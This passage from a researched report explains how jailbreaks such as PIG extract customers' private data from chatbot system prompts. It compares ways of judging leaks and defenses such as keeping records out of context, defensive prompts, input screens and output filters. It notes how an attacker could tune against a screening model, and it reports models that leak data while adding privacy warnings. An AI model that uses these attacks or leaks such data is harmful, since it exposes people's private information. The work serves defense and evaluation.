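Exact matching works well for the TrustLLM secrets because they are hard to guess. The driver's license numbers in the printed examples consist of a letter and six digits, which allows 26 million combinations. A model that outputs the right one has almost certainly copied it from the system prompt.

The absence of a match proves much less. If the bot writes Farid's account number with spaces that aren't in the record, spells out the digits or encodes them, a simple substring test finds nothing. It also misses the last four digits on their own, which may be enough to pass a security check. If someone asks for Farid's number and gets Joan's, the test records a failed attack even though the bot has leaked a real customer's data. The success rates for PIG and every other method in the comparison could therefore understate how often the models disclosed personal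 data.

The problem is worse for information that can be stated at different levels of precision. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, gave eleven models a personal profile, a task and a limit on how precisely they could describe one attribute. With a limit of "country only", a model writing about someone from San Francisco may mention the United States but not California. In 62% of violations, the model revealed a less precise version of the private value that was still more specific than the limit allowed. Exact matching would have missed all of these. The benchmark covers location, age, ethnicity and occupation, so the figure doesn't apply to account numbers, but it is relevant to home addresses, where revealing only the street or neighborhood can be harmful.

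An alternative is to have another language model judge whether each response discloses anything. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, found that such judges often disagree. They collected 125,000 responses from five models, using 55 jailbreak strategies and 70 types of PII, and evaluated them with language-model judges and guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe text. One request was for a person's tax number in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The reply decoded to a harmless phrase, but one guard model reported that it decoded to a nine-digit number, and several others assumed that it contained the real tax number. Evaluators also disagreed about a reply that had "[REDACTED]" in place of the number.

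The large set had no human labels, so it could show disagreement but not who was right. For that, Nakka and colleagues had people label 350 of the responses, of which 218 were disclosures and 132 were not. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

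| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.022 |
| Best single guard model | 69.2% | 0.343 |
| Majority of 5 language-model judges | 70.4% | 0.336 |
| Best single language-model judge | 80.3% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, stronger version | 85.4% | 0.708 |

Most guard models did no better than chance. Labeling every response a disclosure would have matched people's labels 62% of the time. The best language-model judge did much better alone than the judges did by vote. Nakka and colleagues' system, PrivacyEvalClaw, did best by letting a model call on decoders, PII detectors and other judges before it decides. Its labels still differed from people's on about one response in seven, and a version with a smaller underlying model barely beat the best single judge.

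Even the human labels don't show that a secret leaked. The names came mostly from the Enron emails, but as far as Nakka and colleagues know, the requested values were never in that corpus. A response could count as a disclosure because it presented private details as fact, even if they were false. This is reasonable to measure, since a false medical history can also harm someone, but PIG's success rate measures something different. When the tester knows the secret, a program can search for it in its usual formats and encodings, so a judge only has to assess partial and paraphrased disclosures.

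## Which defenses address the attack

Wang and colleagues tested PIG against only one defense, a system prompt that tells the model to protect privacy. For every other defense, the evidence comes from tests of other attacks or from how the defense works. An operator such as the phone company has the most control over what it puts in the context, and changes there also give the most protection.

### Keeping records out of the context

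The phone company's bot has four customers' records in its system prompt and relies on the model to decide who may see them. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, advises against both choices. It says that operators shouldn't treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and that the underlying mistake is leaving authorization to the model.

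A reworked bot would have no customer records in its system prompt. Ordinary code would check Ines's login, find her customer number and fetch only her record. A stranger who hasn't logged in would get a bot with no records. PIG might still get the model to begin a compliant answer about Farid, but the model would have to invent the digits. No prompt could extract the other three customers' records from Ines's session, because the model would never receive them.

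This works only if the code takes the customer number from the login. If the model chooses which name to look up, a jailbreak can make it look up Farid, which puts his record back in the context. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly says that contextual information can inform a decision without itself granting authority. The bot can use a message from someone claiming to be Farid to learn what the caller wants, but that message shouldn't give the caller access to Farid's record.

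*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested whether models can enforce such rules themselves. Three models received explicit lists of permitted tools but did not reliably keep to them. A filter outside the model hid forbidden tools and checked each call, which cut unauthorized calls to 0%. That result should carry over to other models because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that the login system and the list of tools are sound.

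The phone company can go further by keeping the account number out of the bot's context. It gave the bot the records to check callers' details, but code can do this instead, comparing what the caller types with the record and returning only "match" or "no match". The company would need to limit the number of tries, since each answer lets a caller test a guess.

Ines's own record may still leak from her session. Someone with her password can ask for it, and hostile text in a document she uploads might get the model to send her record elsewhere. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system that blocks any agent action without an explicit permission. The paper compares such attacks to phishing, which access control alone can't prevent either. But a failure of the access check is easy to spot, because the lookup log will contain a fetch of one customer's record for another customer's session.

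### Telling the model to protect privacy

Many operators rely on instructions instead. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 public applications on six platforms and succeeded with 1,064. About 3% of the leaked prompts contained developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses. Roughly 52% of the leaking applications had instructions meant to prevent leaks. These instructions clearly failed often, but we can't tell how much they helped without the same figure for the applications that didn't leak.

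The PIG tests allow a more direct comparison. These are the success rates with the plain and defensive system prompts:

| Model | Direct request, plain | Direct request, defensive | PIG, plain | PIG, defensive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7b | 0.36% | 0% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Mistral-7b | 71.8% | 4.29% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 40.7% | 2.50% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 89.6% | 0.71% | 100% | 99.6% |
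| GPT-4o | 8.57% | 0% | 97.1% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.57% | 0% | 85.7% | 31.4% |

On LLaMA3, the instruction nearly eliminated leaks from direct requests but made almost no difference against PIG, so an operator who tested only with direct requests would overestimate its protection. The instruction helped more against PIG on GPT-4o and considerably more on Claude 3.5.

One possible reason is that PIG could keep searching on the open models until a reply contained possible PII, while the closed models were tested on prompts that the search had already produced. If so, the instruction is more useful against a fixed attack than against one that can adapt to it. The closed models may also simply follow instructions better, and the paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A defensive instruction also doesn't always reduce leakage. On Mistral, the success rate of Cipher, which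 re-encodes the request, rose from 21.8% to 36.1% when the instruction was present.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They ran prompt-leaking attacks on three small open models, including the LLaMA2 and Mistral models from the PIG tests, and measured

$$\mathrm{DAR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{def}}}{A_{\mathrm{def}}+A_{\mathrm{adv}}}$$

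Here *A*def is the average attention from the reply's tokens to the defensive instruction, and *A*adv is their average attention to the attacker's message. The ratio tended to be lower when attacks succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply. PIG optimizes the opening of the reply, so it may work partly by drawing attention away from the instruction. However, the study didn't include PIG, and the lower ratio may not be what made the attacks succeed.

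Defensive instructions also work better on some newer models than on others. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 synthetic images of sticky notes containing PII, with a user claiming to be unable to read their own handwriting. A defensive system prompt cut leakage from 38.2% to zero on GPT-5.2, from 20.4% to zero on Grok-4, and from 74.4% to 2.2% on Claude 4, but leakage stayed at 60.6% on Gemini-3 Flash.

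Yet the same instruction cut Gemini's leakage from 50% to zero on 24 real screenshots, and from 89.6% to zero when the PII was in plain text. Because the screenshot sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its leakage rate extends to about 14%. Still, an operator evidently has to test an instruction on the kinds of input its service receives. None of these tests used an optimized attack, so the good results are more comparable to the direct requests in the PIG paper than to PIG itself.

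When an instruction fails, the reply may still look careful. Without the defensive prompt, Claude 4 disclosed the PII in 372 replies and followed the disclosure with a privacy warning in 331 of them. Wang, Tang and colleagues estimate that a checker that looked for cautious language first would have reported a leakage rate of about 28%, although the actual rate was 74.4%.

### Better-trained models and input screening

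An operator can also switch to a model that resists more attacks. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *SPORE*, put the 560 TrustLLM queries to newer models, using 20 demonstrations that no search had optimized:

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 9.3% |
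| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.6% | 16.1% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version is a warning to operators who choose a cheaper model to save money. Retries matter too. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-5.4, that would be 41% after five attempts. The actual figure was 28.4%, so some queries seem to be consistently harder than others. Five attempts still nearly tripled the success rate, which is a good reason to limit repeated requests and test each prompt more than once.

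Cui and colleagues did not run PIG. Resistance to unoptimized demonstrations is weak evidence of resistance to PIG, because GPT-4o also resisted such demonstrations but leaked most of the private data when PIG edited them.

The same study tried screening prompts before they reached the model. A separate safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gave the prompts with 20 demonstrations an average "positive rate" of 94.5%. This appears to be a risk score rather than the share of prompts the screen would block, since the paper also prints a positive rate for a single prompt. The paper gives no figure for harmless messages, so the result doesn't show how many real customers a screen would turn away. Another prompt-based attack, allowed up to 20 guesses per secret, did far better on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeding on about 70% of first attempts. Its prompts had an average positive rate of only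 about 11%.

A screening model might recognize PIG's prompts because they all contain the same kind of demonstrations, but an attacker with a copy of the screening model could include its score in the search. Detectors built for other attacks may not help much. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, which detects attempts to hijack a model's instructions, caught only 38.3% of their prompt-leaking queries.

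An older kind of screen looks for text that a language model finds improbable. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured this with perplexity, whose logarithm is the average loss per token:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(X)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so their perplexity is high. A perplexity filter caught at least 99% of them on each of five open models, but it also flagged about 6% of harmless prompts on average. A version that checked the text in short windows flagged about 9% of harmless prompts.

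Perplexity filters are untested against PIG. PIG's search starts with readable text and makes some of it less readable. Under the entity rule, those changes fall in names and numbers, which are hard to predict even in an ordinary message. A threshold strict enough to catch them might also block a customer who types a real account number.

### Checking replies before they go out

The phone company knows every account number it holds, so code can check each of the bot's replies before it is sent and block any that contains a number not belonging to the logged-in customer. PIG's attack success rate counts the same exact matches, so this filter would bring it to zero regardless of the prompt. The filter has to hold back the whole reply until the check is finished, because if the bot streams its text word by word, the caller may have most of the number before the filter finds a match.

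A score of zero would overstate the protection, because altered and partial disclosures that exact matching misses would still get through. Removing spaces and punctuation before the comparison would catch some of them. The company can look for the rest by planting invented customer records in a test copy of the bot and having people read the replies that pass the filter. It should also limit how often a user can trigger a block, because a blocked reply can confirm that a guessed number is real.

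Filtering is harder when the operator doesn't have a list of the secrets, for example when customers upload documents. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared five filters on PII that six models had copied from their prompts. They scored each filter on each type of PII with F1, which combines how many leaks a filter catches with how often its alarms are correct, and then took a weighted average:

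$$F1_{\mathrm{risk}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight *w* was 1 for mild items such as job titles, 3 for items such as phone numbers, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. GLiNER2, a small model that finds names, numbers and similar items in text, scored 0.84 on average. Claude Opus scored 0.74 as a judge, and pattern rules scored 0.63.

The averages hide large differences between models. The Opus judge scored above 0.99 on replies from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on those from DeepSeek-R1, where the pattern rules did best with 0.64. An operator should therefore test filters on its own bot's output before choosing one. The tests should include any visible reasoning, because asking the models to reason step by step raised average leakage from 52.3% to 86.3%. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss PII in the reasoning, which may also end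 up in logs.

Broad filters can make a service worse. Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper, which looks for statistical signs that a reply reveals the system prompt. On LLaMA2, it cut the leakage score to 2.6 out of 10, compared with 5.4 to 6.1 for defensive instructions. But the quality of ordinary replies also fell, from at least 7.1 out of 10 to 4.0. A filter that searches replies for known account numbers should cause far fewer false alarms.

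A filter that searches replies for a secret can't catch one that reveals the secret without stating it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a secret in the context can slightly change a model's answers to unrelated requests, even when the model refuses to disclose it. They recovered four-digit secrets from such answers in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6. More emphatic instructions to protect the secret made it easier to recover from both that model and GPT-5.4.

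This is a more immediate concern for PINs than for account numbers. With eight-digit secrets, the attacker recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by guessing. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable when secrets had four or more digits. The attacker also had to know the secret's length and study the model beforehand. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that refusal training, privacy instructions and output filters are not enough while secrets are in the same context as the text being generated. Removing the records also avoids this problem.

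### Protecting the training data

The remaining defenses are mainly for whoever trains the model. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that no single record has much effect on the result. In its basic form, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*, a method *M* must satisfy

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

If *M* is the training process and Joan's forum post is the record, the model must be similar with or without her post. A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee. At *ε* = 1, her post can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 2.7, but at *ε* = 8 the limit is almost 3,000.

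Wang and colleagues list differential privacy among the techniques they left unexplored. Differentially private training would not have changed their system prompt results, because it limits what a model learns from its training data but does not stop the model from copying a record in its prompt.

Some methods do apply differential privacy to text in the prompt. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) generates synthetic texts from private ones, adding noise to limit the influence of each original. In a test on Enron emails, the output contained no private addresses at *ε* = 1, 4 or 8, though the attack was a simple request for them. This method could suit a bot that needs examples of typical customer complaints, but not one that has to tell Ines her exact account number, because the noise is meant to hide such details.

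Model editing removes specific memorized items after training. Ruzzetti and colleagues find passages that make a model reproduce PII, then adjust its weights so that it produces a harmless placeholder instead. In GPT-J, this cut the Enron email addresses extracted with 200-token prompts from 537 to zero, and the phone numbers from 161 to 5. When they edited email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses together, total leaks fell from 2,655 to 5, with little change in performance on standard language tests.

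The method needs the training data and a list of items the model is known to leak, so the phone company couldn't use it on a closed model it rents. It also doesn't protect Farid's record in the prompt. It looks promising for Joan's number, but the researchers attacked the edited models only with fixed prompts. A gradient search like PIG's might still find a prompt that extracts the number.
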